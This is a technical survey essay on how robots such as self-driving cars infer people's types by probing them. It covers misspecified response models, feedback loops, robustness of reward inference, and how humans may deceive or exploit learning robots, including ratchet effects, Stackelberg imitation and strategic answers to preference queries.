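The 2016 method scores an action by its expected information gain, which is how much entropy the action should remove. This equals the uncertainty about the driver's reaction minus the uncertainty that would remain if the car knew her type. In the car's model, 55% of all drivers yield, so the uncertainty about the reaction is 0.993 bits. Knowing the type would leave 0.595 bits on average, so the car expects to gain 0.40 bits about the type from the nudge. With the correct rates, 20% of drivers yield, the two figures are 0.722 and 0.675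 bits, and the expected gain is only 0.05 bits, about an eighth of the car's estimate.

This changes what the car does. Suppose the car is set to nudge only if it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits, enough to justify the discomfort and delay. It will nudge, although with the correct rates it would calculate a gain too small to justify nudging. It will also prefer the nudge to any gentler test that it correctly expects to yield, say, 0.1 bits. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in the design of scientific experiments. Under a wrong model, expected information gain can favour designs that look highly informative but yield less information than expected.

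A car with the right rates would learn 0.05 bits. For the misinformed car, one nudge lowers the log probability it assigns to the driver's true type by 0.35 bits on average, so it would have known more if it had stayed in its lane. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a measure for this kind of loss, called generalised information gain, which counts the information an experiment adds or removes relative to the true model. Computing it requires some idea of the true model, which the car lacks.

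The nudge appears successful when judged by the car's own uncertainty. Entropy falls by 0.46 bits on average, more than the 0.40 bits its response model predicted, because refusals are common and each one makes the car much more certain. The drop in entropy measures how much more certain the car has become, which matches how much it has learned only if the response model is right.

A probing car also collects most of its evidence when it nudges other drivers. If a driver has learned that the car retreats, this is when her learned habit shows up. In ordinary traffic, where the car isn't testing her, she may behave just as the model predicts. Tang and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between the situations a learner selects and those it will later face, which can amplify the effect of a wrong model. Their remedy is to choose data that are representative as well as informative,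 and that counteract the model's known bias. For a car, representative data would mean giving more weight to how someone drives when the car isn't probing.

A simpler safeguard is to assume that people are less predictable. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that models that allow for more variation in the observations suffer less from this bias. If the car's model used yield rates of 70% and 35% instead of 90% and 20%, the probability of "defensive" after three refusals would be 0.09 instead of 0.002. However, "assertive" would still be the closest type for a driver who yields 30% of the time.

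Abdulsamad and colleagues go further and plan for the worst case. They let an imaginary opponent distort the model up to a fixed bound and choose the experiment that holds up best. A larger bound makes the planner more cautious, and as the bound grows, the estimated value of every experiment approaches zero. Someone has to set the bound before seeing any data. For the nudge it would have to be large, since learning cut the defensive drivers' yield rate from 90% to 30%.

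### The loop, and where it stops

So far the yield rates have been fixed at 30% and 10%. On a real road they would change, because the car acts on its belief about the driver. Once it classifies a driver as assertive, it gives way to her. Holding her speed has saved her a few seconds at no risk, so she is less likely to yield next time. Her refusals then raise the car's estimated probability that she is assertive, and it gives way sooner.

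If the defensive drivers' yield rate falls from 30% to 10%, they react to a nudge exactly as assertive drivers do, so a nudge carries no information about which type a driver is. Yet the car wrongly concludes that they are assertive even faster than before, because each nudge now multiplies the odds on "assertive" by 5.6 on average instead of 2.7.

A driver can start this loop without wanting to mislead the car, although one who wanted to could start it on purpose. The car doesn't have to recognise her, as long as she remembers it. But the car's retreat must depend on what it believes, as it did in the 2016 trajectories, because a retreat by fixed rule, like the drone's, involves no inference.

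*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), an economics paper, describes this feedback cycle for learners in general. A learner's behaviour affects the feedback it sees, it interprets that feedback through a wrong model, and its new belief changes its behaviour again. The paper adds that the direction of the resulting bias is often not obvious. It is obvious in the nudge example, because the car gives way and so rewards the reaction it misreads.

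Esponda and Pouzo (2014) prove in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that if behaviour in a process like this settles down, it settles at a point where each player does what is best given her belief. That belief is the closest fit, in Kullback-Leibler terms, to the outcomes that everyone's behaviour produces.

The nudge example has two stable outcomes. In one, the driver refuses to yield, so the car wrongly infers that she is assertive and gives way, which makes refusing her best choice. In the other, the same driver yields, so the car correctly infers that she is defensive and moves across, which makes yielding her best choice. The 58% yield rate is roughly the dividing line between these outcomes. The car could therefore end up with a correct or a wrong belief about the same driver, depending on how their early encounters went.

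The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will ever settle, and it leaves out players who consider how their actions will affect what others do later, as some drivers surely do.

In practice, the yield rate stops falling when drivers no longer benefit from refusing to yield. Some nudges leave a driver no safe choice except to brake, whatever she expects the car to do, so the rate can fall only so far. It can also stop falling because the car stops probing. Once the car gives "defensive" a probability of 0.002, its model predicts that another nudge would provide only 0.003 bits of information, and almost any drawback to nudging outweighs that. If the car carries its belief over to later encounters, it will then give way to her and never see a reaction that could correct that belief. If it resets its belief each time, it will probe again and make the same mistake.

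A rule that forced the car to keep testing would not be enough either. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a player with a misspecified model can hold wrong beliefs even if it keeps experimenting, so this problem differs from the more familiar one of a learner that explores too little. The loop is harmless if the yield rate stays above 58%, or if the driver gains nothing by refusing.

The loop as a whole remains a deduction, since the study with 36 encounters supplies only the human half of it.

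### How much error an inference can survive

The nudge example involves a large modelling error, and a small one might do no harm. Researchers have studied the effect of small errors mostly in reward inference, where the hidden type is a whole reward function that the robot infers from behaviour.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model will infer a reward that correctly identifies the best actions if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. It will also rank all other courses of action correctly if its only mistake is the temperature (how noisy it assumes the person's choices are). A model of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much the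 person cares about later rewards) or wrong dynamics (what is likely to happen after each action).

In the nudge example, the error is in the assumed dynamics, because for the driver, the car's retreat is part of how the world responds to her actions. The car can therefore infer the wrong type even if she is noisily rational in exactly the sense it assumes. The error concerns the car's own behaviour, the one thing in the scene that its designers might have been expected to know.

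Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics or the discount rate can lead to a very wrong reward. In that first paper, two years earlier, they had thought that slightly wrong dynamics would presumably lead to a slightly wrong reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where zero means that they rank all courses of action identically, and show that the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. This can happen because behaviour never determines a reward uniquely. Many rewards produce the same behaviour under one set of dynamics but different behaviour under another, so a robot that assumes slightly wrong dynamics can infer a reward far from the true one. They also prove that no continuous behavioural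 model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good inference when the person's behaviour differs even slightly from what it predicts.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful view in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too have a negative theorem. For any dataset of continuous actions, there is a human whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes and for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. But to construct this human they had to alter her behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Then

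expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D(human‖model)

where c measures how strong the concavity is, and the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually encounters. Under this condition, a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a robot's model of a person affect the reward it infers. They first simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged the dynamics in small grid worlds, then people who misjudged the dynamics in a moon-landing game. They also recorded ten real people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. They trained a policy to imitate these players and moved the robot's model step by step from near-optimal play toward that policy. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved, and no small modelling error produced a disastrous inference.

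Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain distance between reward parameters, although two rewards can be close on that measure and rank everything in opposite order. They also consider the concavity condition opaque, and note that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. Hong and colleagues concede much of this and give a simple navigation task that violates concavity. The two sets of results are still compatible, because Skalse and Abate establish limits on what can be guaranteed, while Hong and colleagues report what happened with some natural errors in two kinds of game.

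The hopeful result is less reassuring for probing than it seems. If driving style were a continuous scale from assertive to defensive, with the assumed yield rate rising evenly from 20% to 90%, the car would place the experienced defensive driver only a seventh of the way towards defensive. The theorem applies to this version, but her behaviour is so far from the model that the theorem's limit on the error exceeds the largest error possible on the scale. The negative theorem is also harder to dismiss as unrealistic here. Learned reactions differ from the model mainly where the robot probes, so the model is wrong about the observed actions even without an adversary choosing where the errors occur.

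In one of Hong and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrators were still learning the landing task, and inference again improved steadily as their behaviour moved closer to what the model assumed. A driver who is getting to know the car instead moves away from the behaviour the model assumes.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning. The earlier models of human suboptimality that it reviews assume a person's policy is fixed over time. The paper considers an observer who watches someone improve at a task but can't see the rewards she receives. Suppose the observer knows only that her average regret vanishes, meaning that in the long run she does about as well as the best fixed behaviour. The observer can then learn which action is best for her by copying her latest choice, but no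 method can reliably recover how much she values the alternatives. If she is converging on Boltzmann behaviour at a known noise level, the observer can also infer the rewards from how often she makes each choice.

The experienced driver resembles the harder case. The car can learn that holding her speed is now her best response, but this is true of both types of driver, so it doesn't reveal which type she is. Her case is also less favourable than the one the theorems assume, because their observer only watches, whereas the car observing her is also what she is reacting to, and it adapts its behaviour to hers.

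Experienced drivers are still readable. With the correct rates, ten reactions were enough to identify the defensive driver with a probability of 0.82. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various systematic biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between the biases. For a probing car, the equivalent of knowing the bias would be modelling what the driver expects the car to do.

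Some errors are harmless, including several in the nudge example. The assertive drivers' drop in yielding from 20% to 10% only makes the car identify them faster. Wrong guesses about noise also do little damage. If first-time drivers weighed the same rewards but were twice as noisy as the car assumes, defensive ones would yield 75% of the time and assertive ones 33%, still above and below the 58% threshold respectively. They would have to be about seven times as noisy as assumed before the car began to mistake defensive drivers for assertive ones. Considering only two types also partly protects the car from Skalse and Abate's worst cases, which rely on a much larger choice of rewards.

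*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a broader condition for a robot that chooses the situations in which it observes someone. The inferred reward carries over to new situations about as well as the person's own behaviour does, provided that a single reward close to her true one explains what she does in all of them. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her goal or noisier than expected, but not a driver who brakes for a nudge from a human driver and holds her speed when the same nudge comes from a car she knows will retreat, unless the model treats those as different situations.

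## When people act to mislead the robot

In the nudge example, experienced drivers refuse to yield because refusing saves them time immediately. A driver can also have a reason to refuse when it delays her, if refusing will change how the car treats her later. She is then deceiving the car, because she is acting to change its belief.

Suppose the car wants to merge ahead of her. If she holds her speed, the two vehicles hesitate side by side and she gets through three seconds later than if she had let it in. But the car keeps a record of her behavior, and she expects to meet it ten more times. Each time it gives way to her, she saves two seconds. If refusing today raises the car's chance of giving way at each later meeting by 0.5, compared with yielding today, she saves an average of one second per meeting. Over the ten meetings that comes to ten seconds, more than the three she loses today.

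More generally, deception pays when

c < n · g · Δ

where c is the immediate cost of the misleading action, n is the number of later encounters it affects, g is what the person gains each time the robot gives way, and Δ is the rise in the robot's chance of giving way. This driver needs only four later encounters to come out ahead. The same condition covers a false answer to a robot's question, which usually costs less than a misleading manoeuvre.

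A person's refusal is evidence that she is trying to gain something later only if refusing leaves her worse off now. Otherwise she would refuse anyway, so the refusal is no evidence of deception. The car can rarely distinguish the two cases, because whether refusing leaves her worse off depends on what she expects the car to do.

The condition also assumes that one refusal is enough. If she had to repeat the act at every meeting, she would lose three seconds each time to gain an average of one, so deception would never be worthwhile. She avoids this if the car stops probing after a few refusals. An outdated response model also makes Δ larger. Suppose the car gives way with the same probability it assigns to "assertive". Under the fixed response model from the nudge example, that probability is 0.89 after one refusal and 0.18 after one yield, so Δ is 0.71. With the correct rates for experienced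 drivers, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.25, so Δ is only 0.31.

A driver who meets a car only once has no such motive. When n is zero, any misleading action that puts her at a disadvantage is a net loss. She can still exploit the car, because exploitation, unlike deception, depends on her knowing the car's habits rather than on the car remembering her. She may know from the rest of the fleet, or from a friend, that these cars stop for anyone who doesn't, and she can use that knowledge immediately. The woman in Austin who regularly cuts off Waymos doesn't need any of them to remember her.

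So n depends partly on how the company stores beliefs. If the car deletes its belief after each encounter, she can deceive it only within that encounter, for example by refusing the first nudge to discourage another. If the whole fleet shares a profile of her, every fleet car she meets counts towards n.

### When everyone refuses

The discussion so far assumes that the car takes refusals at face value. If its designers understood that drivers have an incentive to mislead it, the car would not take refusals at face value, and the outcome would depend on what all the drivers do.

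Suppose again that half the drivers are defensive and half assertive, and that the car forms its belief from a single nudge and keeps it for ten later encounters worth two seconds each. Assertive drivers always refuse to yield. If all defensive drivers yielded, a refusal would prove that a driver was assertive, and the car would give way to her in all ten later encounters. A defensive driver who refused would then lose three seconds at the nudge but gain 20 later, so defensive drivers won't all yield.

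If every driver refuses to yield, the car can't infer anything from a refusal. Its belief should stay at 0.5, and it gives way half the time. But a driver who yielded would reveal that she was defensive, and the car would never give way to her. Refusing is still worth ten seconds to her, so she refuses too.

Game theorists call this *pooling*. Different types of driver choose the same action, so the car can't use it to tell them apart. Each defensive driver still loses three seconds to the nudge. A car with the fixed response model would treat the same refusals as evidence and give way to everyone 89% of the time.

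Pooling lasts as long as a defensive driver loses less than ten seconds by refusing. If she would lose more than 20, no defensive driver refuses, and a single nudge separates the types. Between those limits, some defensive drivers refuse and others yield. If refusing loses them 15 seconds, a third of them refuse. A driver who refuses is then 75% likely to be assertive. That inference saves a defensive driver exactly the 15 seconds she loses by refusing, so she has no reason to prefer either choice.

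### The ratchet effect

Economists worked out this logic for factories long before anyone applied it to robots. A manager who beats this year's target can expect a harder one next year, so she holds output back. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed this *ratchet effect* in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*.

Their model, set out at length in an earlier report of the same title (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983), has two periods and two players, a central planner and a firm. The firm's productivity is fixed at either high or low, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays a lump sum plus a bonus per unit, observes the output, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and sets new terms for the second period. It cannot commit in advance to how it will revise the terms.

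A low-productivity firm has no reason to hide its productivity, because the planner always sets the second-period terms so that it just breaks even. A high-productivity firm reveals its productivity if it produces the amount that suits it best, and the planner then takes all of its second-period profit. To avoid this, it can produce as little as a low-productivity firm would, though it then earns less in the first period.

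Whether the firm hides its productivity depends on how this cost compares with the later profit, discounted for the delay. If hiding costs less than the profit the firm could expect from a planner who had learned nothing, both types produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing. If hiding costs more than the firm could earn even from a planner who was certain that its productivity was low, the firm reveals its productivity. Between these limits, it hides some of the time. The limits correspond to the 10 and 20 seconds in the driving example.

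The planner can pay the firm to be honest. When a higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a one-period relationship. If the firm cares little enough about the future, the one-period bonus is enough.

A probing car is much like this planner, since it revises its behaviour after each encounter without a commitment to how it will do so. Its evidence may also be harder to interpret. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a principal who sees only a cost or a profit, which depends on both the agent's ability and an effort the principal can't observe. A driver's refusal is similarly ambiguous, because it may reflect her type or her effort to hide it.

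### Imitating another type

A leader who can commit in advance has more options than the planner. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies such a leader, who knows the possible follower types, their payoffs and how common each type is. She announces a menu of what she will do against each type, and the follower can then behave consistently as if he were a different type.

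In their main example, a ranger agency can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely. Against type A, the agency does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected payoff of 0. Against type B, it should split its time evenly. If a type-A poacher reacts to the patrols exactly as type B would, the agency mistakes him for type B and splits its time evenly. His payoff then rises from 0 to 1, and the agency's payoff against him falls from 0.5 to 0.

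The agency can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against type B, just enough to make a real type-B poacher prefer area 2. A type-A poacher who wants to pass as type B must then attack area 2 as well, which would leave him worse off, so he behaves honestly. With this change, the agency loses only 0.005 against type B.

Gan and colleagues prove that even a roughly optimal menu is intractable to compute in general, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise over menus and must make honesty each type's best choice. They also show that ignoring deception can make the leader lose an arbitrarily large share of her payoff. Deception can also help her, however. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation makes the leader confident enough to commit to cooperating,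 and both end up better off.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, removed the list of types. Their leader knows only her own payoffs and learns the follower's from his responses, but he can act as if he had any payoffs throughout the interaction. They prove that he can steer her to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself however he responds. He can also compute, in polynomial time, which payoffs to fake.

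To mislead the leader, the follower picks the outcome he wants and reacts to all her other strategies in ways that hurt her, so that this outcome appears to be her best option. Checking his behaviour for consistency would not expose him, because some set of payoffs would explain all of it.

A real driver has far less freedom. If a car recognises only two types of driver, a defensive driver's only useful lie is to act like an assertive one. A longer list of types might describe honest drivers better, but it would also give dishonest ones more types to imitate. Unlike the follower that Birmpas and colleagues describe, a real driver also has to physically carry out some of her threats, at her own risk.

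### Teaching a learner and then exploiting it

In the imitation models, the follower plays one role throughout. A follower can also change his behaviour once the learner has come to rely on it. *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (Sandholm, 2007) discusses this danger, now known as the *get-taught-and-exploited problem*.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, explain how this kind of deception arises in two-player games where one side wins what the other loses. A program can play an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it a certain average result against any opponent. It can often win more by learning the opponent's mistakes and playing the best response to them. Against someone who always folds, for instance, it should always raise. But that strategy can itself be exploited, because an opponent can fold on purpose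 for a while and then start playing good hands against a program that raises with anything.

A program isn't safe just because it risks only what it has already won. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of a program that is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds and risks at most $1 in each remaining round. The opponent may have been playing perfectly all along, and the $50 may be luck. They concluded that no program can exploit an opponent and still guarantee its equilibrium result on average. Later work overturned that conclusion for repeated games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that a program can guarantee safety if it keeps adjusting how much it is willing to risk.

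*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure, in which the program builds a conservative model from the evidence so far and certifies the resulting strategy before using it. The paper criticizes earlier learners because their model of the opponent determines how much they stand to lose, and the opponent may have manipulated that model. The same criticism applies to a probing car.

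*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) proves that teaching can benefit the teacher even when the teacher has no access to the learner's software. The learner is a bandit algorithm, which keeps a running average of what each action has earned and favours actions that might turn out to be good. The teacher first rewards one of the learner's actions until its average is high, then switches to behaviour that makes the action a bad choice, but the learner keeps choosing it for a time. The theorem covers only games whose payoffs meet three conditions. In those games, the teacher earns strictly more this way than from the best fixed strategy against a rational opponent.

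A driver could refuse the robot's nudges when she has time to spare, so that it learns to give way to her when she is late. Poker illustrates how this kind of teaching works, but it exaggerates the conflict, since neither driver gains from a collision.

### Learners that react slowly

Deception works only if the robot acts on what it has learned while the person still cares about the outcome. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) use this to build a defence in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. They assume that the person knows the learning algorithm and values a payoff one round later at γ times its present worth, where γ is below one. A γ of 0.9 could mean that after each encounter she has a 10% chance of never meeting the robot again.

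If the robot ignores each reaction for D rounds, a lie can't affect anything sooner than that. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything the person could still gain from it is worth at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

She will never sacrifice more than this amount now. To keep the sacrifice below ε, a delay of

D = T · ln(T/ε), with T = 1/(1 − γ)

is enough, rounded up. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the robot must wait 70 rounds. Her reactions are then close to her honest best responses, and the robot can learn from them with any method that tolerates small errors.

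The car can deter a lie with a much shorter delay when the lie makes the driver lose more time up front. With γ = 0.9, the ten seconds that she would gain from her refusal are worth only 5.9 seconds to her today. If the car also ignores the refusal for the next four encounters, the gain is worth 2.8 seconds, less than the three she would lose by refusing. A lie that lost her only half a second would still be worthwhile until the car waited nine encounters, so a moderate delay would not deter it.

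The delay slows the robot's learning. The simplest way to build it in is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, so that with a delay of 70 each copy learns from only every seventieth encounter. This can multiply the robot's *regret*, the payoff it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start, by as much as 70. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by collecting reactions in batches and choosing a more varied set of tests for each batch. For pricing and security patrols, the delay then adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. With their general method for games with finitely many actions, the closest match to yielding or refusing, the regret still grows in proportion to T.

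For a commuter who meets the car once every working day, 70 encounters take 14 weeks, during which the car has to treat her like a driver it has not encountered before. That delay may be acceptable for inferring a lasting trait such as driving style, but it makes the inference useless for attention, which the 2016 method was designed to detect, because a driver who is looking at her phone now may look up within ten seconds.

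The delay does not help with adaptation or exploitation either. It makes a person do what is best for her in the present encounter, and for an experienced driver that is still to hold her speed.

The defence also relies on the person being less patient than the robot. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) start from a pricing result they call the No Learning Theorem. If a buyer is strategic and as patient as the seller, the seller can learn what the buyer is willing to pay, but can't earn more by adjusting prices to the buyer's past purchases than by charging the best single-round price every time.

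Albert and colleagues then show that pricing is unusual. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can benefit from learning approaches one as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic and as patient as the leader. But the leader must be able to commit to how she will use what she learns, or the ratchet effect returns. A company could publish its cars' policy and promise to stick to it, but drivers would have reason to doubt the promise, because Waymo has already made its cars more assertive once. A dispute over who goes first may also be more like haggling over a price than like a random game, because one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

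Instead of assuming impatience, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, limit how much the follower can manipulate. He knows how the leader learns, and he has a budget C for his total squared deviation from honest responses over T rounds. In the worst case, even the best learning policy has a regret of the order of

max{log T, min{C, T}}

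With no manipulation, the regret grows very slowly. With a larger manipulation budget C, it grows in proportion to C. If C grows as fast as the number of rounds, the leader keeps losing a constant amount per round however long she learns. A simple learning policy achieves this rate. The limit comes from the manipulation itself, so a cleverer algorithm can't remove it.

Their proof shows why accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If the leader can reliably tell two similar types apart, one of them can gain by copying the other, since the leader will learn the copied type just as accurately. They also give an example in which a little manipulation helps the leader because it happens to offset a bias in her estimates, but more manipulation hurts her.

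### Whether people calculate like this

These models assume the follower knows how the learner updates its estimate and can weigh the effect of each reaction against later gains. A real driver usually doesn't know whether the car recognises her, how long it keeps its estimate or how much one refusal changes it, so she can't calculate n or Δ.

She is also unlikely to discover deception by trial and error. Erev and Roth (2007) defend simple learning models as descriptions of how people behave in laboratory games. Someone who learns by repeating whatever has just worked will find exploitation quickly, because the car gives way within seconds. Deception starts with a loss, and in the example it later saves an average of one second on each of ten trips, which nobody would notice among the delays from traffic lights. A driver who learned only from results would probably try it once and stop.

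The driving studies can't show whether people drive deceptively to mislead a robot, because even the car that people met 36 times didn't hold a belief that they could manipulate. For now, deceptive driving is a possibility inferred from the incentives, whereas drivers openly describe exploitation.

Co-workers are more likely to mislead a robot. According to Freixas and colleagues, managers in planned economies had long recognised the ratchet effect before economists modelled it properly. A warehouse worker whose robot partner sets the pace according to how fast she packs is in the same position as those managers. She works with the robot all day, it can identify her, and she can guess the rule without seeing any code. If she packs slowly for a week, she may lose a small bonus but get an easier pace for months. Güçlü and colleagues prove a lower limit on regret that also holds for approximately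 rational followers, so she doesn't have to calculate precisely.

A slow-reacting robot would deter her less than it would deter the commuter, because a worker who expects to keep her job has little reason to discount next month's shifts. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the delay that Haghtalab and colleagues prescribe rises from 70 rounds to 922.

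## Strategic answers to a robot's questions

The warehouse worker has to pack slowly for a week to mislead her robot, but if it asked her what pace she prefers, she could mislead it with one false answer. False answers take little effort, and when a robot chooses its questions one at a time, each answer can also affect what it asks next.

### How a robot learns from choices

People can say which of two robot arm movements they prefer, though most can't say how many centimetres the arm should keep from their laptop. A question that asks them to choose between options is a *preference query*, and *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to learn from the answers. The robot represents each option ξ by features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and assumes that the option's value to the person, R(ξ), is a weighted sum of those features. The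 weights are the person's type. The person's answers follow the same exponential response model as the drivers' reactions, so if one option is worth one unit more to them than the other, they pick it 73% of the time.

After each answer the robot updates its belief about the weights and, like the probing car, looks for the question with the highest expected information gain. The expected gain depends partly on how hard the question is for her, because the robot learns little from an answer that would be uncertain even if it knew her weights. Suppose the robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed up to 10 m/s equally likely. If it used a popular older method, which selects questions to rule out as many candidate weights as possible, it might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. She can't tell these apart, so her answer would be nearly random. Bıyık and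 colleagues proved that the older method's ideal question is a choice between two identical options. A robot that maximises information gain instead looks for questions that she finds easy but whose answers it can't predict. If she prefers the slower of two clearly different speeds, the robot's belief shifts towards low speeds, and it asks about those next.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same selection rule and nearly the same response model. Their robot first watches a person demonstrate a task and infers which features she attended to poorly. It then asks about those features and tells her which ones it is unsure about. In simulation, the targeted questions outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few, and in a user study both changes improved what the robot learned. The method assumes honest answers. Someone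 who wanted to mislead the robot would learn from its explanations where a false answer has the most effect.

### False answers that change the next question

A person has no reason to lie to a robot if she is its only user and her answers only help it please her. That changes if the questions themselves have consequences. Economists face this problem in laboratory experiments because they pay participants according to their choices. In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, Echenique and Prasad (2019) studied what happens when the experimenter also adapts each question to earlier answers. They call a method *incentive compatible* if the person can't gain noticeably by answering falsely.

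In their first setting, the experimenter wants to find out how much a lottery ticket is worth to a person. Say the ticket pays $8 or nothing on a coin flip, and it is worth $3 to her. The experimenter first offers her a choice between the ticket and $4, then halves the range of possible values after each answer, and at the end carries out one of her choices at random. If she is honest, she takes $4, turns down $2 and takes $3, so she ends up with $4, $3 or a ticket worth $3 to her. If she answers as though the ticket were worth $5, she turns down $4 and then takes $6 and $5, so she ends up with the ticket, $6 or $5. Turning down $4 risks leaving her a dollar worse off, but it raises both later offers, and her answers lead the experimenter to overestimate what the ticket is worth to her.

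A warehouse robot would create the same motive if it offered a worker a bonus for taking the heavier cart and raised the offer whenever she refused.

Echenique and Prasad let people exaggerate and then correct for it. The experimenter offers a person money in place of a lottery and raises the offer step by step until she accepts. She then receives either the accepted sum or the lottery, and the longer she has held out, the less likely she is to receive the sum. If that probability falls steeply enough, and people's valuations of money are reasonably regular, she overstates her value by about one step, which the experimenter can subtract. The same payment rule works with a binary search, which cuts the number of questions needed for an error of 1% from roughly 100 to roughly seven. The correction is itself a fixed response model, because it assumes that everyone exaggerates as the theory predicts.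 An honest person's answer would be corrected unnecessarily, but with small steps the error would be small.

In the second, harder setting, the experimenter wants to know how likely a person thinks each of n outcomes is, such as rain, snow or sunshine tomorrow. She could use binary search on each outcome in turn, which takes on the order of n · log(n/ε) questions for an error of ε. But if she bases the payment on the last question, the person does best to answer as though the last outcome were nearly certain, because that guarantees the person a large sum. Everyone would answer this way whatever they believed, so the experimenter could not correct the answers to recover their beliefs.

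The solution uses a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays someone according to the probabilities she states and what then happens. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 60%. If the experimenter simply paid her the probability she had given to the actual weather, honesty would earn her 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. Claiming 90% would earn her 0.58, so she would exaggerate. The spherical scoring rule divides each payment by the length of the stated probabilities as a vector:

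payment = βᵢ / √(β₁² + … + βₙ²)

where β is the stated belief and i is the outcome that occurs. Honesty now earns her 0.72 and claiming 90% earns her 0.64.

Echenique and Prasad's algorithm infers a person's beliefs from her choices instead of asking for probabilities directly. It keeps a set of all beliefs consistent with her choices so far. In each round it picks two beliefs from this set, offers her a choice between the payments that the rule attaches to them, and discards every belief that her choice contradicts. It pays out only the last choice. If she has lied, the remaining beliefs are far from her own, so she expects both of the last options to pay poorly.

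The algorithm needs on the order of

n^(3/2) · log n · log(n/ε)

questions, provided that the experimenter tolerates a small possible gain from lying. This is √n · log n times as many as the manipulable search, or about 3 times as many for four outcomes and 46 times for 100, leaving out constants. Echenique and Prasad describe the difference as subpolynomial, which is too generous for a factor that includes √n. They also have a simpler method that removes the gain from lying for a much wider class of preferences, but it works through the candidates one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of things the experimenter wants to learn.

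A robot can't adopt the scoring rule directly. The rule requires payments and a later event to check answers against, and no later event reveals how close a person wants the robot's arm to her laptop. But a robot could borrow the principle that only the last choice counts, and that the options in that choice suit the kind of person she has claimed to be.

### Two people and one thermostat

People also have a reason to lie when they share a robot. Suppose a household robot controls the heating for two people, one of whom likes 22 °C and the other 18 °C. It asks both for their preferred temperature and sets the heating to the average, so if both are honest they get 20 °C. But if the first says 26 °C and the other is honest, the average is 22 °C, which is what she wants. She is deceiving the robot, because she answers in order to change what it believes about her.

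The robot can't prevent this by asking for choices instead of numbers. If it asks "20 or 22?" and moves up whenever she picks the warmer option, she can keep choosing it until the robot infers she likes 26.

The second person can retaliate. If the robot accepts reports between 16 and 26, the first person does best by reporting 26 and the second by reporting 16, and the room settles at 21. They would also get 21 if they preferred 25 and 17. The temperature then depends on the limits of the scale, and the robot can learn from the reports only who wants it warmer, much as pooling hides the difference between types of driver.

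If a third person who likes 19 joins them, the robot can set the median, the middle report. The median of 18, 19 and 22 is 19. If the first person reports 26 instead of 22, it is still 19. If she reports 17, it falls to 18, which she likes less. She can move the median only by reporting a number below 19, which takes it further from what she wants, so she has no reason to lie. With only two people, the robot can add a fixed report. The median of 18, 22 and a fixed 20 is 20, and reporting 26 instead of 22 doesn't change it.

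This works when each person's only goal is to bring the result closer to her own ideal point, a condition that *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) states. Someone who likes the room either cool or warm but hates anything in between has no single ideal point.

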